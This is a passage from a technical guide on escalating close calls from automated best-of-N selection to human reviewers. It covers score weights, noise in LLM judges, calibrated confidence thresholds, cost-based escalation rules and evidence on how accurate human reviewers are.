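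Applying this to a margin rule would be awkward because the weights depend on the response as well as the criterion, so the same criterion can count for more in one candidate's score than in another's. Suppose one response meets two of three criteria and the judge is equally sure about each, which gives a score of 0.67. Another meets only one, but that criterion gets a weight of 0.8 because the judge is very unsure about the two failures. The second response wins by 0.13, and the system accepts it without asking anyone.

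### Testing weights before use

A team can test its weights on old pools before relying on them. For two candidates and two terms, it can calculate the weight at which the winner changes. In the example with fixed scales, Q is ahead of P by 0.05 on fit. With a cost scale from $0 to $5, P is ahead by 0.40 on cheapness. If w is the weight on fit, P wins when

(1 − w) × 0.40 > w × 0.05

which means that w must be below 0.889. The chosen weight of 0.7 is well within that limit. With a scale from $0 to $20, P is ahead by only 0.10 on cheapness, and Q wins when w is above 0.667. There, lowering the weight from 0.70 to 0.65 would change the choice.

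With more terms or many pools, it is easier to try random weights. The team agrees on a reasonable range, such as 0.6 to 0.8 for fit, and draws a thousand sets of weights within it. For each old pool, it counts how often the winner changes and how often the lead crosses δ. If the outcomes are known, it also counts how often the change replaces a good candidate with a bad one, since a pool with two equally good patches may change winner constantly without harm.

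A weighted score may reliably identify the worst candidate even when it can't identify the best. In Ahuja's comparison of four models, the weakest averaged 3.15 out of 5 and the others scored between 4.09 and 4.31. Ahuja argues that no plausible weights would move the weakest model out of last place. The other three were so close that their order depended on which judge scored them, which means the data can't establish which model is best.

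The team should also check for rank reversals. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025) describes a test that replaces a losing option with a worse one and checks that the winner stays the same. Passing this test on a few pools doesn't prove that the scales are sound. In the data that *PEJWAK* examined, removing any option changed the range of at least one criterion, but five of the removals reversed no pairs.

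Finally, the team should compare each term with real outcomes to confirm that higher values are better. In an early robot experiment, Ramesh and Huang rewarded smooth movements because smoothness seemed safer. But the smoother plans gave the robot's controller less time to settle, which raised the risk of a collision. Any positive weight on smoothness would have favored the less safe plans.

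## What a small lead over the second candidate means

A small margin can mean that the top two candidates are about equally good, in which case either will do. It can also mean that one is clearly better but the score is too rough to show which. A person's choice can improve the result only in the second case.

A small lead can mean that the two candidates are almost equally good, or that the scores are too imprecise to show which is better. Suppose one candidate leads by 0.005. If scores are usually within about 0.002 of their true values, the leader is very probably better, but by too little to matter. If scores are often off by 0.05, the true gap could plausibly be 0.1 in either direction, and picking the wrong candidate could be a real loss.

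Rough scores caused many of the close calls in the chatbot benchmark that Landesberg studied. The judge's separate scores tied in 67% of the comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. In a further check with two responses per prompt, having the judge compare them directly raised its share of the available gain from 21.1% to 61.2%. Direct comparison revealed many differences that the separate scores had hidden, so it makes sense to try it on the top two candidates before asking a person.

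Harmless ties are also common. On many issues, all eight of Bahrami and colleagues' patches fixed the bug. Merging near-duplicates removes some of these ties, but not those between correct patches that look different.

### The chance that the leader is better

With a simple model of the error, a margin can be converted into a probability. Suppose each measured score is the candidate's true score plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The difference between two errors then has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. If nothing else is known about the candidates, the probability that the leader's true score is higher than the runner-up's is

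Φ(m / (σ√2))

Here m is the margin and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In the first worked example, R led Q by 0.036. If σ is 0.05, then m/(σ√2) is 0.51, and the chance that R is really better is Φ(0.51), or about 0.69.

| σ | Margin of 0.036 | Margin of 0.05 | Margin of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.96 | over 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

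An escalation threshold of 0.05 is therefore strict when the score is precise and lax when it is noisy. If σ is 0.05, a system with that threshold can accept a leading candidate that has a 24% chance of being worse than the runner-up.

The weights affect σ as well as the margin. If all the error is in fit, σ is the fit weight times the error in fit. An error of 0.083 in fit gives a σ of 0.05 when fit has a weight of 0.6, and 0.083 when fit has all the weight. So R's lead of 0.036 under the 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 weights and P's lead of 0.060 on fit alone have the same 0.69 chance of being real. But with δ at 0.05, the system asks a person about R and accepts P. Setting the threshold on the probability instead of the margin would treat the two cases alike.

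### Measuring the error

The usual way to estimate σ is to score the same candidates several times. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes a procedure in which a judge scores each response three times from 0 to 100. The average is the final score, and the standard deviation of the three scores measures the noise. Three scores give only a rough estimate of the noise for one candidate, so it is better to average the variances over many candidates and take the square root.

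If the system ranks candidates by the average of k scores, the error falls to σ/√k. Averaging four scores would cut σ from 0.05 to 0.025. If R still led by 0.036, its chance of being better than Q would rise from 0.69 to 0.85.

Judge noise can be large. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when two models each scored the answers to 29 questions 50 times, repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, and 44.7% of the variance in scores was noise from the judges. The difference between two single scores would have an error of about 0.85 points, so a runner-up that trailed by a full point would still have a 12% chance of being better.

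Tests usually give the same result every time, so repeating them reveals no error. The uncertainty comes from which tests happen to be in the set. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, treat test items as a random sample. If two candidates get different results on a share q of n items, and their true pass rates differ by d, the measured difference has variance

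(q − d²) / n

Suppose patch A passes 120 of 200 tests and patch B passes 110, so A leads by 0.05. If A passes every test B passes plus ten more, the standard deviation of the lead is about 0.015, and the lead is reliable. If A passes 50 tests that B fails, and B passes 40 that A fails, the standard deviation is about 0.047, and A's chance of being better is only 0.85. A system that stores only pass rates can't distinguish the two cases, because their pass rates are the same.

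### Errors that repeated scoring misses

Repeated scoring, like repeated voting, detects only errors that change from one repeat to the next, so it won't detect a misreading that the judge makes every time.

An error that adds the same amount to every score cancels out of the margin, but some errors help certain candidates more than others. If a fix has to work on Windows and the judge overlooks this each time, patches that fail on Windows gain an advantage that doesn't cancel, and repeating the scoring won't reveal it. A badly chosen weight has the same effect. In the first example, raising the fit weight from 0.6 to 0.7 puts Q ahead of R, but rescoring with the old weights would never show this.

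Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested how much repeated scoring helps, using 12 judges and 2,377 student essays. One or two scores per essay were enough for a judge to be fairly consistent with itself. Even when repeated scores were averaged, the judges were less accurate than a second trained human on three of the four English essay sets. Sunkavalli concludes that repetition makes a biased score more precise without removing the bias. Much of the variation between repeats came from the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is, so lowering the temperature will reduce the measured σ without improving the judge.

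The judges also differed in severity. Their average scores for the same Portuguese essays were up to 219 points apart on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Severity doesn't affect the gap between candidates when one judge scores the whole pool, but it does when different judges or versions score different candidates. One change of version moved scores by 133 points, which would shift a composite score by 0.08 if fit had a weight of 0.6.

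### Why the top score is partly luck

The leader's measured lead tends to overstate its real advantage, because candidates with errors that raise their scores are more likely to come first. The formula Φ(m / (σ√2)) doesn't correct for this, since it applies to two candidates chosen before anyone has seen the scores.

Hu and Tang adapt a standard statistical model of this effect. Suppose the true scores in a pool have standard deviation s. The share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences is

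r = s² / (s² + σ²)

On average, the highest score among K candidates exceeds the pool's average score by κ × √(s² + σ²), where κ is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Only the fraction r of that advantage reflects a real difference in quality.

If s and σ are both 0.05, r is one half. The best of four candidates appears to be 0.073 above average but is really about 0.036 above it. For the best of sixteen, the apparent lead over the average is 0.125 and the real one is about 0.063. A larger pool yields a better winner, but the winner's score is also more inflated.

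The same model shrinks the lead over the runner-up. The expected true lead is r × m, so R's lead of 0.036 becomes 0.018. The probability that the leader is better becomes

Φ(√r × m / (σ√2))

which lowers R's chance from 0.69 to 0.64. When r is close to zero, the probability is close to one half. If that is because the candidates hardly differ, the choice doesn't matter. If it is because σ is very large, it may matter a great deal.

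Hu and Tang measured the effect in systems where a language model rewrites its own instructions, producing four new versions each round. With 16 test items, the winner's real advantage over the round's average was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. In another check with 16 items, shrinking the measured advantages by an estimate of r reduced the average overstatement from 5.0 percentage points to 0.6, but estimates of r from a single run were imprecise.

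When every candidate has the same σ, shrinking leaves the ranking unchanged, so it doesn't find a better winner. It helps the system judge how far to trust the winner and when to ask a person. Over complete runs, the more cautious acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tested didn't reliably beat keeping whichever version scored higher.

A simpler remedy is to score the top two again and calculate the margin from the new scores alone, which don't include the luck that helped put a candidate first. Hu and Tang similarly tested the first and last versions of the instructions on 64 new items. This removed the average bias in the measured improvement, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

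A statistical test can also account for the leader having been selected for its high score. Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, proved that if an ordinary two-tailed test finds a significant difference between the two highest scorers, the leader can be declared the best of the whole pool, with no correction for the pool's size. With a 5% limit on false confirmations and independent normal errors that share a standard deviation σ, the margin must be at least 1.96 × σ√2. For a σ of 0.05, that is 0.139, almost three times the example threshold.

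That rule compares only the top two candidates, so it can fail when some scores are noisier than others. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (2025) shows that the runner-up is then not always the strongest rival. For example, a third-place patch that has been through only a few tests may have a better chance of being the best than a thoroughly tested patch in second place.

### Testing the threshold on people's choices

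These formulas all depend on an estimate of the error, and repeated scoring can miss the most serious errors. A more direct approach is to compare the system's picks with choices people have already made and set the threshold so that the two agree often enough.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed such a method for a judge that compares two responses. It works as follows:

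1. The judge sees a few examples of one annotator's preferences and estimates the probability that each response is better. It repeats this with examples from other annotators, usually five in all. The average probability for the preferred response is the judge's confidence. Jung and colleagues call this method simulated annotators.
2. The team collects a calibration set, usually 500 pairs for which it knows which response people preferred.
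3. Starting from a very strict threshold, the method lowers it step by step. At each step it looks at the calibration pairs that the judge would decide, counts its disagreements with people, and calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. It keeps the last threshold before the limit rises above the target.

With two responses, the margin between their probabilities is twice the confidence minus 1. A confidence threshold of 0.9 is therefore the same as a margin threshold of 0.8.

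The upper limit allows for the possibility that the judge did well on the calibration set by luck. If the judge disagreed with people on 5 of 100 accepted pairs, the observed rate is 5%, but the upper limit at 90% confidence is about 9%. Even with no disagreements, the judge needs at least 22 accepted pairs to bring the limit below 10%.

Jung and colleagues tested their method on a set of summaries, aiming for 90% agreement with people, and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data. The method used three judges of increasing strength, passing a case to the next judge when the current one's confidence was too low. It decided 55.7% of the cases and met the target in 90.8% of the splits. They also tried GPT-4 with a threshold based on the observed disagreement rate, without the upper limit. This decided 57.7% of the cases but met the target in only 47.5% of the splits. Taking GPT-4's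 confidence at face value met the target in 42.0% of the splits.

The guarantee applies to the accepted cases as a group, so a particular accepted case may still have a high risk of error. "Agreement" also means agreement with the majority of annotators, who may all prefer a wrong answer.

Jung and colleagues also compared how much people agreed on the cases the judges decided and on those they declined to decide. Three to five people judged each case, and the share who took the majority side averaged 0.902 for decided cases and 0.815 for declined ones. Random guessing by so few people would average between 0.69 and 0.75, so people agreed well above chance even on the declined cases. Some of the declined cases were probably matters of taste. Asking the user about them still makes sense if the choice is the user's, but a reviewer standing in for the user might have different tastes.

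### From pairs to larger pools

Choosing from a pool is harder than comparing two candidates. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges were less accurate when they had to score a correct run above all of four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with one alternative at a time. One reason is that every extra candidate could be a bad one that gets a high score by luck.

The judge's confidence also becomes a less useful guide as the number of candidates grows. Jung and colleagues' method assumes that a stricter confidence threshold leads to higher agreement with people. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, tested this with pools of 5, 10 and 20 responses. They compared 20 thresholds in pairs and counted how often the stricter one gave lower agreement. The share would be 0% for a perfect confidence measure and about 50%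 for a random one. For GPT-OSS-120B, their strongest judge, it rose from 11% with 5 summaries to 30% with 20. For Llama-3-8B on chatbot responses, it rose from 24% to 46%.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the way the judge divides its probabilities, which must add up to 1 across all the candidates. A larger pool leaves less for each candidate, including the best, and is also likely to contain more strong rivals. The top probability can therefore be low because the judge is unsure or because several weak candidates each received a small share.

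The method decides in two steps. The first narrows the pool to a shortlist. For each calibration case, the method records where the judge ranked the candidate that people preferred. It then finds the shortest list that would have included the preferred candidate often enough. With n calibration cases and an allowed miss rate of α, it sorts the recorded ranks in ascending order and uses the rank in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the list length.

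Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and α is 0.10, so the cutoff is the 90th value when the preferred candidates' ranks are sorted in ascending order. The judge ranked the preferred candidate first in 55 cases, second in 22, third in 14 and lower in 8. The first two ranks cover 77 cases and the first three cover 91, so the 90th value is 3. The system therefore keeps the top three candidates for every new task. This technique, called conformal prediction, ensures that the shortlist contains the preferred candidate with probability at least 1 − α.

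The second step applies a margin rule to the shortlist. It first rescales each simulated annotator's probabilities so that they add up to 1 over the shortlist, which removes the effect of the discarded candidates. A candidate scores higher if more simulated annotators put it first, if they give it higher probabilities, and if those probabilities are similar to one another. The margin is the difference between the top two scores. Li and colleagues set its threshold with Jung and colleagues' step-by-step test, allowing an error rate of ε among cases where the shortlist contains the preferred candidate.

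The system agrees with people if the preferred candidate is on the shortlist and the system then picks it. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the guarantee for accepted cases:

P(agreement) ≥ (1 − ε)(1 − α)

With both error rates at 0.10, this is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The guarantee has only a 90% chance of holding, because an unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold that is too low. It also assumes that accepted cases miss the shortlist no more often than cases in general. Li and colleagues checked this in six combinations of judge, dataset and pool size. In all six, the miss rate fell as the margin threshold rose. In one, it dropped from 8.4% with no threshold to 0.5% with a strict one.

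The next table compares this method with a one-step margin rule. GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, each pool had ten candidates, and the target was 81% agreement. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decided itself. "Target met" is the share of 1,000 random splits in which agreement on the accepted cases reached the target.

| Dataset | Coverage, one step | Coverage, two steps | Target met, one step | Target met, two steps |
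|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 56% | 70% | 76.4% | 96.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 50% | 64% | 71.7% | 95.4% |
| HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless responses) | 58% | 72% | 79.3% | 97.1% |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 55% | 69% | 74.8% | 96.3% |

The two-step method decided 64–72% of the cases, compared with 50–58% for the one-step rule, and met the target far more often. When the judge had to decide every case, it agreed with people only 54–60% of the time. Rescaling the probabilities seems to account for most of the gain. Without it, the two-step method decided 57% of the summary cases instead of 70%, almost the same as the one-step rule.

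The pools may have been easier than those a best-of-N system produces. When a prompt had too few responses, Li and colleagues had other models add some by imitating a response that people had not preferred. Eight attempts by one generator could be much closer in quality, which would probably lower coverage.

A team could set δ for a composite score with the same step-by-step test. It would need a few hundred past pools in which a person saw all the candidates and their costs before picking one. It would also need to recalibrate δ whenever it changed the weights, because new weights change every margin.

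All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and future cases are random draws from the same source. A new generator, an updated judge or a different mix of tasks can break this assumption. Jung and colleagues tested a change of generator by calibrating on responses from some models and judging responses from others. The method still met its target more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. That result is encouraging, but they didn't test a change in the tasks or the judge.

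### Where confidence finds errors

A threshold is useful only if the judge tends to be unsure when it is wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) examined this with JEV, a fast and inexpensive judge that returns only a probability for each possible verdict. Uncertain cases went to a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, instead of a person, so the results show how JEV's errors related to its confidence, but not how well a person would have handled the uncertain cases.

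On 4,850 items from three public benchmarks, a confidence of 0.9 separated the cases well.

| JEV's confidence | Items | JEV correct | GPT-6 Astra correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 3,744 | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Below 0.9 | 1,106 | 67.7% | 75.0% |

The stronger model had an advantage only where JEV's confidence was low. The order of the candidates also affected JEV's verdict mostly in those cases. Swapping the two responses changed the verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, but JEV's original confidence was 0.9 or higher on only 3 of those 95.

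JEV's confidence was less reliable when the worse answer was more elaborately written. The chance that a correct verdict had higher confidence than an incorrect one was 0.84 when the two answers had similar styles and 0.76 when the worse answer was more elaborate. A value of 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't help distinguish correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Among JEV's verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was more elaborate, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was.

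For general prose without a reference text to check against, the figure was 0.498. JEV was right on 53.5% of these items, and its average confidence was 0.91. Two other judges were also barely better than chance, with even higher confidence. No threshold helps here, because large margins are no more reliable than small ones.

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, found a similar limit for a rule that sent cases to a larger model when the margin between a small model's two most probable answers was smallest. When the rule could send half of all cases, it raised accuracy over random selection by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points on reading comprehension and 2.5 to 5.6 points on topic classification. On questions that tested knowledge and reasoning, it was barely better than random selection because the small models were often confident and wrong. The larger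 models could have corrected many more of those errors, but the margin didn't identify which cases to send.

A threshold that works for one kind of task can therefore be too low for another. Li and colleagues simulated this by using small samples from two benchmarks, one much harder for JEV than the other, to choose JEV's threshold. They allowed a loss of up to two percentage points compared with using GPT-6 Astra for everything. When they chose the threshold based on the sample's loss, the actual loss exceeded two points in 40–50% of the simulations, and larger samples didn't help. Most of the sample came from the easier benchmark, so the chosen threshold tended to let through too many errors on the harder one.

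A cautious estimate of the loss reduced the failures to about 5% with 96 labelled pairs. Setting a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced them to 0.6%. In a later live test on two new sets of difficult tasks, Li and colleagues used the cautious rule with 100 labelled pairs for each set. The combined system matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy of 90.2% on 570 pairs, but only by sending 74% of them to GPT-6 Astra.

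## When a person's time is worth spending

Suppose a review takes $10 of a person's time and fixing a wrong choice costs $40. If the system is 70% likely to be right, acting without a review costs 0.30 × $40 = $12 on average, so the review is worth paying for. At 80%, that average falls to $8, so the review costs more than it saves.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, turn this comparison into a rule. Let p be the probability that the system's choice is right, c_l the cost of a review and c_w the cost of a wrong choice. Acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w. If the person is always right, escalating costs c_l and nothing more, so it is cheaper when

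p < 1 − c_l / c_w

With the prices above, the threshold is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. It would be 0.90 if a mistake cost $100. In the first worked example, R's lead of 0.036 gave it a 0.69 chance of being better than Q. That is below 0.75, so the system should ask a person.

The rule works correctly only if p is accurate. If a system overstates its chance of being right by 0.10, a threshold of 0.75 works like one of 0.65. The system then decides some cases alone at an average cost of up to $14, when a review would cost $10.

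### A reviewer who can be wrong

A fallible reviewer leaves some errors in place. If the reviewer is right with probability q, escalating costs c_l + (1 − q) × c_w, and it is cheaper than acting alone when

p < q − c_l / c_w

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this threshold for a model that hands its task to a stronger model, but the same arithmetic applies to asking a person. If making a mistake is four times as bad as asking for a review, a reviewer who is right 80% of the time lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.55, so the system should keep R without asking.

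To be worth asking, a reviewer has to be more likely to be right than the system by more than c_l / c_w, which is 25 percentage points here. With two candidates, the leader should be the better one at least half of the time, so at these values a reviewer who is right 75% of the time or less is never worth asking.

The relevant q is the reviewer's accuracy on the cases that the system escalates, which can be far below their overall accuracy. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Individual volunteers had correctly judged whether an animal was present in 96.1% of the photographs. The researchers selected the roughly 1% on which a model was least reliable and showed 80 of them to 198 paid participants. Without any information about the model, the participants were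 right 58.4% of the time. Some of the drop may come from using paid newcomers instead of the project's volunteers. Still, a team that relied on the 96.1% would set its threshold at 0.71, whereas 58.4% implies 0.33.

People and the model also tended to fail on the same photographs. When participants couldn't see the model's answer, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. The sample contained equal numbers of each, but the model was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it would have passed to a person. When the results are reweighted to match that share, people are right about 60% of the time, roughly 2 points better than the model. With an advantage that small, a review is worthwhile only if preventing a mistake is worth about 50 times as much as the reviewer's time.

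### How much a wrong pick loses

The threshold treats all mistakes as equally bad. That suits a task with right and wrong answers, but when two plans are both usable, picking the slightly worse one does little harm. The value of a review then depends on how much the candidates might differ in quality.

Let the true difference between the leader and the runner-up follow a normal distribution with mean Δ and standard deviation s. A perfect reviewer overrules the system only when the difference is negative, and gains its full size. The average gain is

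s × φ(Δ/s) − Δ × Φ(−Δ/s)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the same function as before. For R's lead, Δ is 0.036. If each score has an error of 0.05, s is about 0.071 and the gain is 0.014. Shrinking the lead to allow for luck, as in the earlier example where half of the variance was real, lowers the gain only to 0.012, because the remaining uncertainty shrinks too.

The weights convert composite scores into money. If a cost of 1 stands for $500 and cost has a weight of 0.2, then 0.2 on the composite score is worth $500, and 0.014 is worth $35. At $80 an hour, a 15-minute review would be worthwhile because it costs $20, but an hour's review wouldn't.

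The next table shows the gain from a perfect review for different leads and errors.

| Error in each score (σ) | Exact tie | Lead of 0.036 | Lead of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.011 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.040 | 0.020 |

A person's review is worth more when roughly scored candidates differ by 0.10 than when precisely scored ones tie exactly. However, a fixed threshold of δ = 0.05 sends the tie to a person and accepts the 0.10 lead without review.

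A reviewer's mistakes can remove most of the gain from a review. If someone picks the better candidate 80% of the time however large the difference, the gain from reviewing R's lead falls from 0.014 to about 0.001, before subtracting the value of their time, because they will sometimes reject a leader that was much better. Real reviewers probably make more of their mistakes when the difference is small, and those mistakes do less harm. If a reviewer estimates the difference with an error of 0.071, the same as the scores, the gain is about 0.006.

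### Whether models can apply the rule themselves

A team could let the model decide when to escalate instead of calculating a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models this way. Each model predicted decisions that people had made, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. Most prompts included a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers estimated each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

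The thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means the fitted escalation rate stayed above one half even at perfect accuracy. The prompts didn't include costs, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But GPT-5-mini's 53% suits tasks where a mistake costs about twice as much as a review, while GPT-5-nano's 91% suits tasks where it costs about 11 times as much. A team that swapped one of these two models for the other would change its escalation policy without meaning to.

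DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then set the cost of a mistake at four times the cost of a review, which makes 75% the best threshold. The table shows how often two of the models made the cheaper choice.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

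Training worked better than prompting. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalating if the result exceeds 1. The trained model was right at least 98% of the time on every dataset, including film preferences, which it had not seen in training. Without the hint, however, its answers used an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and only 48–68% of its choices were right when mistakes cost four times as much as reviews.

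The model had learned to apply the rule but not to judge its own chance of being right. A line of code can apply the rule just as well, so the system needs a model that estimates p well.

### Keeping the costs out of the prompt

Telling an AI reviewer how serious each kind of mistake is can make its probability estimate worse. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, asked four AI reviewers to judge patches for 360 software issues, each with one patch that passed its tests and one that failed. The main comparison used 400 patches and two prompts. Both asked for the probability that a patch would fail and a decision to accept or reject it. In one prompt, accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one were equally serious mistakes. In the other, accepting a bad patch was ten times as serious, and the reviewer was told to reject any patch with at least a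 1 in 11 (about 9.1%) chance of failing.

Changing the costs should affect the decision but not the probability, because the patch and the evidence stay the same. But the stated probabilities differed between the two prompts by an average of 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the reviewer. Much of this was ordinary variation, since answers also changed when the researchers repeated the same prompt. In a smaller check, changing the costs moved the probabilities by 2.0 to 6.8 points more than repeating the prompt did. The extra change was clear for three reviewers and could have been chance for the fourth, DeepSeek.

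The changes didn't consistently make the reviewers more cautious. In that smaller check, three of them stated lower risks on average when the penalty for accepting a bad patch was higher. Mistral repeated the threshold from the prompt as its own estimate in 37 of 80 cases where the evidence favoured the patch, and in none of the matching cases with equal penalties.

Kudum and colleagues then compared ways of making the 10:1 decision. The table gives the average loss per issue. Accepting a bad patch loses 10 and rejecting a good one loses 1, so rejecting both patches loses 1.

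| Reviewer | Reviewer decides | Code decides, using probabilities from the 10:1 prompt | Code decides, using probabilities from the equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.550 | 2.400 | 1.130 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.365 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.480 | 2.440 | 1.010 |
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 3.740 | 3.530 | 1.080 |

Moving the decision into code helped only a little by itself. Most of the improvement came from asking for the probability without showing the 10:1 costs. Even so, no reviewer did better than rejecting every patch.

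The researchers also built a pipeline that never shows the reviewer any costs. Code combines the reviewer's probability with a failure score from another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and applies the cost rule. With equal costs, the pipeline accepted 58–68% of the patches and lost 0.69 to 0.85 per issue. At a 10:1 cost ratio, it accepted nothing, because its estimate of a patch's chance of failing never fell below 9.1%.

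Separating the steps therefore avoided the large losses, but the evidence was still too weak to act on. If the system kept the same threshold but asked a person instead of rejecting patches, that person would have to review every one. Half of the patches in this test were bad by design, so a real system with a larger share of good patches might accept some without asking.

### Escalating only exact ties

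Kudum and colleagues also ran a small test that closely resembles a margin rule. Each reviewer scored the two patches for an issue separately, and the system picked the one with the lower risk score. It asked for a direct comparison only when the scores were exactly equal. GPT-5.5 compared the two patches in these cases, both for its own ties and for those of DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral. In the first column of figures, a tie counts for half credit, as if the system had tossed a coin.

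| Scoring model | Correct choices, ties left to chance | Correct choices, ties compared directly | Share of issues tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.8% | 57.5% | 10.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 63.5% | 66.0% | 10.0% |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 54.5% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 73.5% | 76.0% | 9.0% |

The gains imply that the direct comparison was right on about 65–78% of the ties. Many of the tied candidates therefore differed in ways that a closer look could find, which fits the researchers' warning that exact ties may come from rounded scores.

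Escalating only exact ties means setting δ just above zero, which was too low for the three weaker scorers. GPT-5.5 was right 73.0% of the time when it compared every pair, so it could have corrected many of their choices on pairs that weren't tied. For GPT-5.5's own scores, comparing every pair would have been slightly worse than comparing only the ties. Both results match the formula with q, since a higher threshold makes sense only when the helper is more accurate than the scorer. No person took part, so the test can't show how well a human tie-breaker would have done.

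### Whether people do better on close calls

People agree less when candidates are close in quality. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), annotators compared long answers from several AI systems. They agreed substantially more on three systems of clearly different quality than on six that included several of similar quality. Jung and colleagues found that people also agreed less on the pairs that the judges declined to decide. Those pairs were no more alike in length or wording than the rest, so near-copies don't explain the lower agreement.

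People can also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to their own past questions, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. The samples are too small to establish the size of the difference, but the participants were inconsistent even though nobody was better placed to know which answer they preferred.

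A single reviewer may even be a worse guide than the model. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people judge pairs of arguments, and two people chose the same argument only about 56% of the time. The model's choice matched the majority's on 72.0% of the pairs. Matching a majority is easier than matching one person, but the model also did better when compared with one person at a time. Its advantage was about the same whether it had scored the two arguments close together or far apart.

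Other studies found that people did well on pairs that were hard for a machine. *VideoJudge* (2025) asked two annotators to compare 250 pairs of responses about videos. The responses in each pair had adjacent quality ratings, in the range where the study's models disagreed most often. The annotators agreed on 94.8% of the pairs, and each chose the higher-rated response more than 92% of the time. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), three experts grouped answers of nearly equal measured quality. Their groups matched the benchmark on 79.8% of pairs, but they were judging whether two answers were equally good, not which was better.

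The most likely explanation is that these pairs were close for different reasons. *VideoJudge* used a model to produce responses that deliberately differed in quality, so there was a real difference that a person could check against the video. Two persuasive arguments may have no such difference. Asking a person therefore probably helps most when the score is too rough to reveal a flaw that a person can see, such as a patch that fixes the wrong screen.

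A reviewer should also be able to call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they usually picked the same one. Forcing a choice would turn many of those ties into arbitrary votes. The team can also use recorded ties to count how many of its escalations were unnecessary.

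### What to tell the reviewer

An experiment by Bondi and colleagues suggests that showing a reviewer the system's top choice and asking for confirmation can defeat the purpose of escalating a case. Each participant labelled 20 photographs under each of four conditions, which varied whether participants saw the model's answer and whether they were told that the model had deferred to a person.

Participants were most accurate, at 61.9%, when they learned only that the model had deferred. Seeing the model's answer without that message raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model got right, but lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, on those it got wrong, which is worse than guessing. The researchers doubt that the exact pattern will hold for other tasks, and two wildlife experts who took the same survey responded somewhat differently.

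AI advice can sway professionals too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists revising an estimate after seeing AI advice gave the advice almost as much weight as their own first assessment. They appeared to rely on it more under time pressure.

Hiding the model's answer may not be enough, because people can also draw conclusions from its absence. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with breathing failure, which can have several causes at once. The table covers diagnoses the AI got wrong, plus a few it got right but that the study withheld to imitate an imperfect system.

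| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred to them | 55% | 42% | 41% |

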